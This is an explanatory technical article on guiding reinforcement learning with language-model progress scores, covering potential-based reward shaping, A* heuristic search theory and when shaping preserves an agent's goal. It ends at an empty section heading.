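# Using language-model progress estimates to guide reinforcement learning without changing its goal

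## How a model's progress score can guide a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, this can take an impractical amount of trial and error. Researchers have therefore begun to ask a language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), how far along the agent is, and to use the answer to guide training. But the reward defines what the agent is supposed to achieve, so a developer who changes it to speed up learning may also change the task.

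### Basic terms, and why rare reward slows learning

Take a robot arm that has to open a drawer. At each time step the agent observes a *state*, such as the positions of the arm and the drawer, and chooses an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

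G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with a discount factor γ of 0.99. An agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. Discounting therefore favours quick solutions. With γ close to 0, the return depends almost entirely on the next reward.

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. An *optimal policy* has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Several policies may tie for this, and the value they share is the *value function* V*. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state, R(s,a) the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and E an average over chance:

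V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ E V*(s′) ]

An agent that had V* and could predict the result of each action would only need to look one step ahead to choose the best action. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating V* or Q*(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates, often zero, and corrects them from experience. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, each step moves the estimate for the current state toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. To keep gathering experience, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random.

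Suppose the task reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 at all other times. Every failed attempt then has the same return, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) points out. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one failure to another until it reaches the goal by chance, which can take a very long time. If a task requires one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four options for each move, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Even then, with one-step temporal-difference updates, the first success raises the value estimate only for the state just before the goal. The estimate for the state before that can rise only on a later visit, and so on back to the start.

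### From a model's judgment to a number

The simplest way to get a progress score is to ask the model for a rating. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text description of a web page or a game position and asked it to rate progress toward the goal from 0 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more progress. For a simulated robot arm, they showed the model an image and asked to what extent the arm had completed the task.

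A comparison demands less of the model. It sees two descriptions or two images and picks the one that shows more progress, or states no preference. Choices are not yet scores, so researchers fit a scoring function u to them, usually a small neural network, such that

P(i preferred to j) = exp u(i) / (exp u(i) + exp u(j))

matches the model's choices as closely as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities as they were, so the fitted numbers put images in order, but no particular number means "half finished".

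Other methods ask the model directly for a percentage. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, showed a model 30 frames from a video of a robot and asked how complete the task was in each, from 0 to 100. They shuffled the frames, keeping the first as an anchor, because a model that sees the frames in order tends to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot does. For an expert's run of T steps, their target for step t is t/T. A prompt in *SOLE-R1* (2026) is used while the robot is still moving. It includes the previous and current images, the model's last percentage, a warning that this percentage may be wrong, and an instruction to stay conservative when unsure. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers instead of from a written number. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic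 Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two images from the same task to estimate the change in progress between them, assuming that progress rises with time.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build their survey of 114 methods, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, on the point that similar-looking scores can measure different things. A score may measure how far along a task is, which option is better, or how much reward the policy can still earn, and these measures diverge when something goes wrong. If the arm drops a block that it can easily pick up again, progress falls but the expected return hardly changes. Progress and value differ even on a flawless run. In a 100-step task with a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.99, progress rises from 0 to 0.5 by the halfway point, while V* rises from about 0.37 to 0.61. (If the reward were instead −1 per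 step without discounting, V* would be minus the number of steps left, which is progress on another scale.) A progress model may also need memory of earlier steps. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that when a robot has to move several objects, picking up the first and picking up the second can look nearly identical, so a model that sees only the current image may give both the same score.

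### Four uses of the judgment

Some methods **use the progress score as the reward**, giving the agent either the score itself or its latest change at each step. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) takes the second approach and rewards each action by the progress it gains. According to its title, *SOLE-R1* uses the model's reasoning as the sole reward. The agent then learns only from the model's judgment, with no separate task reward to correct errors. Some developers keep a task reward and add the raw score to it. This rewards the agent for success, but the agent can still collect reward by raising the score in other ways.

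**Adding the discounted change to a task reward.** In potential-based shaping the developer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and pays

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s′, where r is the unchanged task reward. Let the score serve as Φ, with γ = 0.99. A step that raises it from 0.4 to 0.5 brings a bonus of 0.095, and the step back costs 0.104, so the agent cannot make a living by going to and fro. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies as they were, given some conditions on how episodes end.

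Müller and Kudenko build their potential from a small vision-language model's comparisons of pairs of images from the agent's own attempts. A network learns scores u from these comparisons, a squashing function maps u to between 0 and 1, and the potential is 0.9 times the result. Terminal states, those that end an episode, get a potential of zero. Because the potential never reaches the goal reward of 1, the final step into the goal always brings a positive reward. An older method, RL-VLM-F, learns its scores similarly but uses them directly as the reward. This is the main difference between the two methods, and the one that matters most for whether the agent's goal is preserved.

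**The progress score can serve as the agent's first estimate of value.** This may be a better start than zero. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) initializes the agent's value function from a vision-language model's progress estimates. Murphy cites a proof that, when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, potential-based shaping with a potential Φ is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ.

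The guess can also replace distant rewards, which shortens the problem the agent has to solve. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) take a heuristic h, which is any prior guess of V*, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. They train the agent on the reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) with the smaller discount factor λγ. Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem, while at λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the discount factor drops to 0.495, and the effective horizon shrinks from roughly 100 steps to about two. A shorter problem takes less experience to solve, but its solution may not solve the original, so Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training. Ordinary potential-based shaping leaves γ unchanged, which preserves the goal but doesn't shorten the problem. Klissarov and colleagues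 suggest in an appendix that a language model's preferences can serve as h.

**Having the model write the reward.** A language model can write a program that judges states instead of judging them itself. For example, the program might compute the distance from the gripper to the handle and from the drawer to its open position. Zhang and colleagues describe several such systems, including Text2Reward, which turns a written task description into reward code, and Eureka, which revises its code after seeing how training went. People can read the program, and running it takes very little compute, whereas calling a large model on every step is slow. The program does need access to the quantities it computes with, which a simulator supplies but a real kitchen usually doesn't. If the developer uses the program's output directly as the reward, the program defines the task, including any mistakes in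 the code, but the output could instead serve as a potential.

### Changing the goal, learning slowly, stopping early

When a guided agent performs badly, the cause may be any of three things that look much the same from outside.

*Goal distortion* is a change in which policies are optimal. Murphy's example is a soccer-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Progress scores can cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer gives the agent the score as reward on every step, and the episode ends on success. With γ = 0.99, an agent that holds the drawer nine-tenths open indefinitely receives a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90, while one that opens it fully receives 1. More training would therefore make the agent better at holding the drawer partly open, not at finishing the task.

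*Slow learning* leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but the agent needs more experience to find one than it would without guidance. A potential that is higher in the wrong places can cause this by drawing early exploration away from the goal. *Unfinished learning* means that training ended before the agent reached an optimal policy, which depends on the training budget as well as the speed of learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) give an example on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They used V* as the potential, so the guidance was perfect and the goal provably unchanged. Yet when they set all the agent's initial action values to 1, or all of them to −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

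A learning curve that levels off at a low value is consistent with all three explanations. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), which shapes the reward with a potential partly drawn from a store of facts about keys and doors, treats a drop in final performance as the clearest symptom of distortion. This is a reasonable symptom to look for, but it doesn't prove distortion. Many learning algorithms guarantee only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and an agent can stay at one indefinitely even though the true optimum hasn't changed.

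A more direct check is to take a run that does the task well and add up its return under the reward used in training. If the agent's failing behaviour earns more than the good run, the reward favours failure over that success. If it earns less, the failing behaviour cannot be optimal under the training reward, and the agent has simply not found anything better. (The second outcome does not prove the goal intact, since some third behaviour might beat both.)

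### What proofs, experiments and exploits can show

Proofs about reward shaping show that it doesn't change which policies are optimal. When their assumptions hold, they apply to every task and every progress score, even absurd ones, whereas an experiment can test only some of them. The proofs don't guarantee that a particular agent will learn an optimal policy in a million steps, or ever.

Experiments compare training runs of a fixed length, with one learning algorithm and a handful of tasks, so they are the right evidence for how quickly an agent learns. They have to measure the original task reward, because an agent can do well on an altered reward without doing well on the original. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 paper reports the discounted task return instead of the more usual success rate, because two policies may both succeed while one takes much longer. These comparisons cannot show that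 the score is accurate, since exploration, the agent's architecture and the way episodes restart also influence the result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better performance does not by itself demonstrate a faithful estimate of progress. Direct checks of the score also have limits. A popular one tests whether later frames of a successful video score higher than earlier ones, but Liang and colleagues observe that any number that rises with time will pass this test.

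A single case of exploitation, in which the agent earns a high signal from the model without doing the task, proves that the signal has a flaw and that an agent can find it. A run without exploitation proves much less, because a longer run or a stronger agent might have found a flaw that this one missed. Liang and colleagues argue that a score must be more accurate the more strongly it is optimized. Choosing the best of ten finished attempts requires only that the score rank those ten correctly. An agent in training keeps generating new behaviour and repeats whatever scores well, so it drifts toward situations in which the score does not reflect progress on the task. A model that grades recorded videos well may therefore still be a poor source of reward.

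## What heuristic search proves about estimates of remaining distance

Heuristic search looks for the shortest route from a start to a goal, using an estimate of the remaining distance. Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, a search program can compute the length of each step and where it leads, so only the estimate can be wrong. Researchers can therefore prove exactly how errors in the estimate affect the search.

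Heuristic search uses costs instead of rewards. If the reward is −1 for each unit of cost and there is no discounting, an estimate h(s) of the remaining cost gives −h(s) as the estimated value of state s. In a task that takes 20 steps, each with a cost of 1, a progress score of 0.6 means h = 8.

### How A* uses an estimate

The standard algorithm is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. Their running example is a road map on which h is the straight-line distance to the destination. For each state n that it reaches, A* keeps two numbers: g(n), the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the estimated cost from n to the goal. Their sum,

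f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

estimates the cost of the best complete route through n. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Put the start on a list of open states, with g = 0.
2. Take the open state with the smallest f, preferring a goal if there is a tie.
3. If it is a goal, stop and return the route to it.
4. Otherwise *expand* it: close it, find all the states one step away, and compute their g and f. Open each of these that is new, or that A* has now reached more cheaply than before, even if it had already closed it. Go back to 2.

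A graph with four states shows what can go wrong. States A and D lie between the start S and the goal G. The steps S–A, A–G and S–D each have length 1, and D–G has length 2. The shortest route goes through A and has length 2, while the route through D has length 3. Let the estimates of remaining distance be h(S) = 2, h(A) = 4, h(D) = 2 and h(G) = 0. All of them are correct except h(A), which should be 1.

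A* expands S and opens A with f = 1 + 4 = 5 and D with f = 1 + 2 = 3. It then expands D, which leads to G at a total cost of 3. G has f = 3 and A has f = 5, so A* selects G and returns the route of cost 3 without expanding A.

### When the estimate guarantees the best route

Hart and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if h is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. If h*(n) is the true cost of the cheapest route from n to a goal, then h(n) ≤ h*(n) in every state. An admissible h is therefore an optimistic estimate of value.

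Call the cost of the best route C*. At any moment before A* stops, follow a best route from the start to the first state n that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest possible cost. A* has already expanded the state just before n at its lowest cost, so it has found the cheapest way to n, and n is waiting on the open list. (If A* has expanded nothing yet, n is the start itself.) Therefore

f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = C*.

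Suppose A* is about to stop at a goal it reached by a route costing more than C*. The f of that goal is also more than C*, since h is never negative. But n has a smaller f, and A* always takes the state with the smallest f, so it would have taken n instead. A* can therefore stop only with a best route. To make sure it does stop, Hart and colleagues assume that every step costs at least some fixed positive amount, which keeps A* from following ever longer routes of negligible cost.

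Admissibility is hard to check, because h* depends on everything that could happen between a state and the goal. *Consistency* is easier, because it concerns one step at a time. A consistent estimate never falls by more than the cost of the step taken:

h(s) ≤ c(s,s′) + h(s′).

If h is also 0 at every goal, it has to be admissible. To see this, take a cheapest route from a state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to a goal, and apply the inequality to each step in turn:

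h(s₀) ≤ c(s₀,s₁) + h(s₁) ≤ c(s₀,s₁) + c(s₁,s₂) + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ h*(s₀) + h(goal) = h*(s₀).

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which a language model must write a heuristic and prove that it has these two local properties.

The converse does not hold, since an estimate can be admissible everywhere and still be inconsistent. Hart and colleagues give an example in which the estimate is 8 at the start and 1 at a city 6 units away. Neither estimate is too high. But if the start is at least 8 units from the goal, the city must be at least 2 units from it, so the estimate at the city leaves out information used in the estimate at the start. Hart and colleagues expected such failures wherever the estimate depends on something other than the state, such as a random number, or where the program computes it more carefully for some states than for others. A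 language model whose answer varies from one call to the next fits this description.

A* keeps its guarantee when a progress score is too high, because the remaining distance then looks too short, but a score that is too low can break the guarantee, as h(A) did above. Telling a model to be conservative when it is unsure, as the SOLE-R1 prompt does, pushes its scores down and makes them more likely to overestimate the remaining distance.

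### A bad estimate leaves the order of the routes alone

It would be natural to conclude that the bad estimate made the wrong route look cheaper. In fact it didn't. Dijkstra's algorithm, an older method for shortest paths, uses no estimate and always expands the open state closest to the start, which makes it A* with h = 0. Goldberg and Harrelson, in *Computing the Shortest Path* (2005), set out the relation between the two algorithms when h is not zero. Replace the cost of every step by its *reduced cost*,

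c(s,s′) + h(s′) − h(s),

and run Dijkstra's algorithm on the new costs. It expands the same states in the same order as A* does on the old ones. The reason is that the terms in h cancel along a route. A state in the middle adds its estimate on the way in and subtracts it on the way out, so a route from S to n has a total reduced cost of g(n) + h(n) − h(S). This is f(n) minus a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change which state has the smallest f.

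For complete routes from S to G, the total reduced cost is the true cost plus h(G) − h(S). Every route shifts by the same amount, so the cheapest route stays the cheapest whatever h is. In the four-state graph the shift is −2:

| Step | Cost | Change in h | Reduced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| A to G | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| S to D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D to G | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The route through A now has a total reduced cost of 0, and the route through D has a total of 1. If h(A) were a million instead of 4, the reduced cost of the step to A would be much higher, but that of the step out of A would be lower by the same amount, so the totals would still be 0 and 1. If there are several goals, h must be the same at all of them, or the shift favours some goals over others. Using reduced costs is equivalent to potential-based shaping. With a reward of −c, no discounting and the potential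 −h, the shaped reward is minus the reduced cost.

A* returns the worse route because the estimate makes it stop too soon. Dijkstra's algorithm can stop when it takes the goal from the open list only because extending a route never lowers its cost. That holds when no reduced cost is negative, which is exactly the condition that h is consistent. Here the step from A to G has a reduced cost of −3, and A* stops before taking it. If A* continued until the open list was empty, it would expand A next and reach G at a cost of 2. The estimate left the objective unchanged, so the equivalent failure in an agent is unfinished learning rather than goal distortion.

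### What an overestimate can cost

If a search slightly overestimates the remaining distance, the route it finds can be only a limited amount worse than the best one. *Using Alternative Suboptimality Bounds in Heuristic Search* (Valenzano, Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues, 2013) proves a general theorem that bounds this difference, and two cases of it are useful here.

If h never overestimates by more than ε, the state n in the proof above has f(n) ≤ C* + ε instead of f(n) ≤ C*. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so A* returns a route that costs at most C* + ε. In the four-state graph, ε is 3, so the bound is 5, and A* returned a route of cost 3. The route's cost can come much closer to the bound. If the step from D to G cost 3.9 instead of 2, A* would still reach G before expanding A, and would return a route of cost 4.9.

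The theorem also implies that some overestimates are harmless. If all costs are whole numbers and h never overestimates by 1 or more, A* must return an optimal route, because no route has a cost strictly between C* and C* + 1. The proof needs the estimates to be nearly right only along one best route, so they can exaggerate the distance from a dead end or a needless detour by any amount.

Errors often grow with distance, and then a proportional bound is more natural. *Weighted A** multiplies an admissible estimate by a number w greater than 1 and expands states in order of g(n) + w·h(n). On a best route,

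g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h*(n)) = w·C*,

so the result costs at most w times the optimum. With w = 2, a task that could take 50 steps will take no more than 100. The same holds for plain A* with an estimate that is never more than twice the true distance, since the argument does not depend on whether the developer inflated the estimate or it came that way.

People accept this loss in exchange for speed. Hart and colleagues already suggested replacing the straight-line distance on a road map with the sum of the east–west and north–south distances. The sum sometimes overestimates the road distance, but real roads are usually much longer than a straight line, so A* would usually still find the best route, often with fewer expansions. As w grows, the distance already travelled matters less, until the search follows the estimate alone.

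### How better estimates save work, and when they don't

The bounds concern the quality of the route, not how long A* takes to find it. For speed, the usual advice is that a larger admissible estimate is better. Goldberg and Harrelson prove a version of this for two consistent estimates that are 0 at the goal. If one is at least as large as the other everywhere, A* with the larger one expands only states that it would also expand with the smaller one, provided it breaks ties the same way. For road maps, they derived lower bounds on the remaining distance from stored distances between every junction and a few chosen landmarks. On a map with 3 million junctions, their best algorithm typically found a shortest path of 1,000 junctions after examining only 10,000.

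An admissible estimate that is inconsistent can waste much of this saving, because A* may have to expand the same state again. Suppose that a direct path of length 3 leads to a state Q with h = 1, and a path of length 1 leads to a state P with h = 6. The goal is 5 beyond Q. A* expands Q first, since Q has f = 4 and P has f = 7. When it later expands P, it finds that Q is one step away, which gives a path to Q of length 2. It must then expand Q again, along with anything beyond Q that it had already explored.

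In the 1970s Alberto Martelli built a family of graphs in which A* expands the same states over and over. In *Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice*, Felner, Zahavi and colleagues (2011) trace A* through a six-state member of the family. It makes 16 expansions, eight of them of the same state, and each further state doubles the work. This result made inconsistent estimates unpopular, but Felner and colleagues show that the doubling requires step costs and estimates that also grow exponentially. Each repeated expansion of a state must lower g, the cost of the best path found to it so far, by at least some minimum amount, and g can fall only so far. If every step costs 1, A* with N different states to expand makes at most N² expansions. For 1,000 states that is a million, which is still a lot but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

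They also measured the damage on 75 maps from commercial games, each a 512-by-512 grid. The baseline estimate was the distance across an empty grid. They prepared ten better estimates from stored distances and picked one at random in each state. The random choice was never less accurate than the baseline, but it was inconsistent, and A* made almost ten times as many expansions with it as with the baseline. A program can avoid most of this loss by using a high estimate in one state to correct a low one next to it, because if one square is at least 30 steps from the goal, its neighbour must be at least 29 away. With this correction, A* made fewer expansions using the random choice than using the baseline, and nearly as few as when it used the largest of the ten estimates in every state.

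Inconsistency can even help a search that keeps no record of the states it has visited. IDA*, a variant of A* that saves memory this way, repeats work whatever estimate it uses. Felner and colleagues ran IDA* on a 24-tile sliding puzzle. Choosing among four estimates at random, instead of always using the same one, reduced the number of states generated from 26.6 billion to 3.4 billion. A state with a misleadingly low estimate often has a neighbour with a better one, which lets the search abandon a bad region sooner.

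More surprisingly, A* may have to search much of the state space even when its estimates are almost perfect. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) examined how many states A* must expand if h is the true distance minus a small constant, such as 1. In one of their tasks, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls the best plan takes 47 steps, so an error of 1 is about 2% at the start. With that error, A* must expand at least 5,046,269 states, half of the total. With an error of 3, it must expand all but 34 of the roughly ten million states.

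This happens because the robot can take the balls in any order, so half of all states lie on some optimal plan. In each of these states, the estimate is consistent with a plan of 46 steps, and A* must rule that out before it can return a plan of 47. Older analyses predicted much less work with estimates this good, but they assumed that no two routes lead to the same state, which is rarely true of real tasks. Helmert and Röger found similar growth in two other tasks, collecting passengers with a lift and stacking blocks. To move the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom, A* must expand more than 103 million states when its estimate is off by 1.

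Most of this work goes into proving that no shorter plan exists. A planner that accepts any plan solves all 20 standard versions of the ball-carrying task in a few milliseconds. Subtracting 1 from every estimate hardly changes which states look closer to the goal, so a search that followed the estimates would go almost straight to it.

### Rank order matters more than accuracy when speed is the aim

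*Greedy best-first search* ignores g and always expands the open state with the smallest h. It is normally much faster than A*, but it offers no guarantee about the length of the route. *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2016) investigates why it sometimes isn't faster, and finds that one estimate can be better than another for A* but much worse for greedy search.

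The clearest example is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 12 disks and four pegs, in which the player has to move a tower of disks without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One estimate counts the moves that the eight largest disks need and ignores the other four. Another adds the moves that the four smallest disks need, so it is closer to the true distance and still never overestimates it. Over 51 starting positions, the fuller estimate cut the average number of expansions by A* from 4.6 million to 2.2 million, but raised the average for greedy search from 771 to 36,023.

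The fuller estimate counts small disks on the target peg as progress, but they have to come off again before a large disk can go there. Greedy search therefore mostly explores positions where the small disks are in place and the large ones are far from it. With the simpler estimate, it can always reach the goal without h rising. A progress score could mislead an agent in the same way, for instance by counting each small item a robot packs into a box as progress when the robot will have to take them all out to fit a large one. Greedy search can return to any earlier state on its open list, but a robot usually can't go back.

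Wilt and Ruml then looked for a measurement that would predict when greedy search works, and found that average percentage error did not. On a sliding puzzle with 11 tiles in which every move costs 1, the estimate was off by 33% on average, and greedy search was the fastest method. When they changed the cost of moving tile number n to 1/n, the average error was slightly lower, at 29%, but greedy search needed more expansions than weighted A*. Percentage error is unlikely to be a good predictor because a perfect estimate divided by 1,000 is almost 100% wrong, yet it would still lead greedy search directly to the goal.

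Rank order better predicted whether greedy search would work well, especially when states were ranked by the number of *steps* to the goal rather than by remaining cost. Kendall's τ measures how well an estimate ranks states. It is the share of pairs that the estimate puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Measured by steps, τ was at least 0.416 in the six problems where greedy search worked well and at most 0.375 in the four where it did poorly. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that about 70% of pairs are in the right order. In one of the failures, a network of cities and local roads, τ was 0.62 for remaining cost but only 0.12 for remaining steps, so states with a low estimate could be few or many steps from the goal.

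Wilt and Ruml chose the 0.4 threshold after seeing these ten results, so the threshold itself is weak evidence. They tested τ more strongly by using it to choose estimates. For the 11-tile puzzle, a program built an estimate from a few tiles, trying different sets and keeping changes that raised τ. Greedy search with the resulting estimate needed 427 expansions on average, compared with 17,641 for a typical estimate based on six tiles and 193,849 for the worst.

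This is encouraging for methods that ask a language model only which of two states is further along, since such comparisons can recover an order but not a distance. The size of h still matters for A*'s guarantees, because A* adds h to the actual cost so far. Multiplying every estimate by 10 would leave τ unchanged but allow routes that cost up to ten times the optimum. Greedy search can also do well when the estimate orders states by remaining cost rather than by remaining steps. In a version of the city network with more direct roads, the estimate's rank correlation was only about 0.07 with remaining steps but 0.95 with remaining cost, and greedy search did about as well as the best weighted A*.

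## When adding a progress score provably leaves the goal unchanged

A bad estimate can make A* return the wrong route, but it cannot change which route is best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a similar result for potential-based shaping in reinforcement learning, where later rewards count for less and actions can have uncertain outcomes. They showed that the optimal policies stay the same even if the progress score is wrong in every state. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a chapter of course notes, traces a similar result back to Porteus in 1975. But the proof has conditions, and a small error in the reward formula can violate them.

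### Why the potentials cancel

Let Φ be any bounded function of the state. Suppose for now that the task goes on for ever and that γ is less than 1. The shaping bonus for a step from s to s′ is

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Let the agent pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first T steps, the extra reward adds up to

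[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. As with reduced costs, everything in the middle cancels in this way (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks toward 0. Since Φ is bounded, the first term disappears and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence this number, because it has not yet acted in s₀. The total is the same for every sequence of states that begins there, so it is also the same on average when chance plays a part. For every policy, then, and not only the best one,

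shaped value of s = original value of s − Φ(s).

Shaping therefore preserves how much better one policy is than another, as well as their order. *Reward Shaping* concludes that a policy close to optimal for the shaped reward is equally close to optimal for the task.

The proof holds whatever Φ measures. When Φ = −h and γ = 1, it is the same as the reduced-cost argument, and h does not have to be admissible or consistent.

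### An example with a decoy

An example task has four states and γ = 0.9. The agent starts at S, which has a progress score of 0. From S it can move to A, which has a score of 0.3, and from A to the goal G. Reaching G gives the task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can also move from S to a decoy D, which the model scores at 0.6 even though it leads only back to S.

Suppose the developer adds the raw score of each state to the task reward when the agent arrives there, and the model gives G a score of 1. The route to G then returns 0.3 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.1. Moving back and forth between S and D brings 0.6 on every other step:

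0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.81² × 0.6 + … = 0.6 / 0.19 = 3.16.

The best policy is now never to finish. If we instead use potential-based shaping with Φ(G) = 0, the step from S to D gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The step back gives −0.6, or −0.54 after discounting, so each round trip totals zero. On the other route, the step to A gives 0.27 and the step to G gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, or 0.63 after discounting, for a total of 0.9.

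| Behaviour | Task reward alone | Scores added on arrival | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A to G | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Back and forth between S and D | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

The last column matches the first because Φ(S) is 0. If the score of S were 0.2, both shaped returns would be 0.2 lower.

Staying at D, if that were possible, would not increase the agent's total reward either. After the initial 0.54, each further step would add 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.06, and with discounting these losses sum to exactly −0.54. An agent always loses the bonus it gets for reaching a high-scoring state, either all at once or gradually.

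Rises and falls in the score no longer cancel out if the agent is rewarded for increases but not penalized for decreases. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

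### What the converse does and doesn't rule out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is that any bonus of a different form may lead to bad policies unless the developer knows more about the task. The core of the argument is short. Imagine a bonus F for which all endless courses of action from a state s collect the same discounted total, C(s). One step followed by any continuation must collect this total too, so

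C(s) = F(s,s′) + γC(s′).

Setting Φ = −C turns this into F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the bonus is potential-based. If a bonus is not potential-based, two courses of action from the same state must collect different total bonuses. One can then construct a task whose reward favours the course with the smaller total bonus, but by less than the difference between the two totals, so that adding the bonus makes the other course better.

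In the original proof, the invented task could move the agent from any state to any other. This is a weakness because a developer usually knows that some moves are impossible, such as a robot on a grid jumping across the room. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds when such moves are ruled out. They require only that wherever a state has two possible successors, the agent might have different actions leading to them.

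The converse concerns bonuses that must be safe for every task reward, so it doesn't show that a particular bonus spoils a particular task. In the decoy example, suppose all the scores are multiplied by 0.1 and added on arrival. Moving back and forth then returns 0.32 and the route to G returns 1.02, so going to G is still the best policy even though the bonus is not potential-based. Any multiplier below about 0.46 works here. But to find that limit, the developer must know the returns of both behaviours, including the one that exploits the score, whereas using a potential doesn't require knowing either.

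### Scores left on final states

Most training runs end, whether at a goal, at a failure or at a time limit. If a run ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) has had no chance to vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaped return as

U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

where U is the return from the task reward. The agent's actions help to determine both where and when the run ends, so the middle term can change which policy is best.

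Suppose the start has a score of 0 and γ is again 0.9. A state one step away ends the episode without success, but the task looks nearly finished there, so the model gives it a score of 0.9. The agent can also take a ten-step route to the goal, which has a score of 1. The early exit returns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The route to the goal returns 0.9⁹ = 0.387 from the task reward and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 from the leftover score, for a total of 0.736, so failing quickly is now optimal. Grześ gives a more extreme case in which one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The state with no reward gives the higher return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

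The original theorem does not cover this case because the episode ends before the leftover score is cancelled. In an endless task, an agent that stayed in the final state would lose (1 − γ)Φ on every step, and these losses would eventually cancel the score. Setting the final state's potential to 0, whatever score the model gives it, fixes the problem. The early exit then returns 0 and the route to the goal returns 0.387, as they would without shaping.

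Two simpler repairs fail. Grześ once suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this leaves the second-to-last state's score in the return, where it can cause the same problem. Giving every final state the same potential, say 1, works without discounting, but with discounting it leaves γᴺ in the return, which favours short runs over long ones even if the short ones fail.

If the final potential is set to 0, the reward for a step from a state with a score of 0.8 is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when the step reaches the goal, and −0.8 when it ends in failure. The difference between the two is still 1, the full task reward.

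Grześ counts the state in which a time limit cuts off a run as a final state too, even if the agent passes through it in the middle of other runs. Its potential should therefore be 0 in that run and can have its usual value in others. If the learning program instead treats the time limit as an interruption and adds its estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards, the state must keep its usual potential. That estimate is of the shaped value, which already contains −Φ(s_N), and the usual potential cancels this term.

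### A missing discount factor

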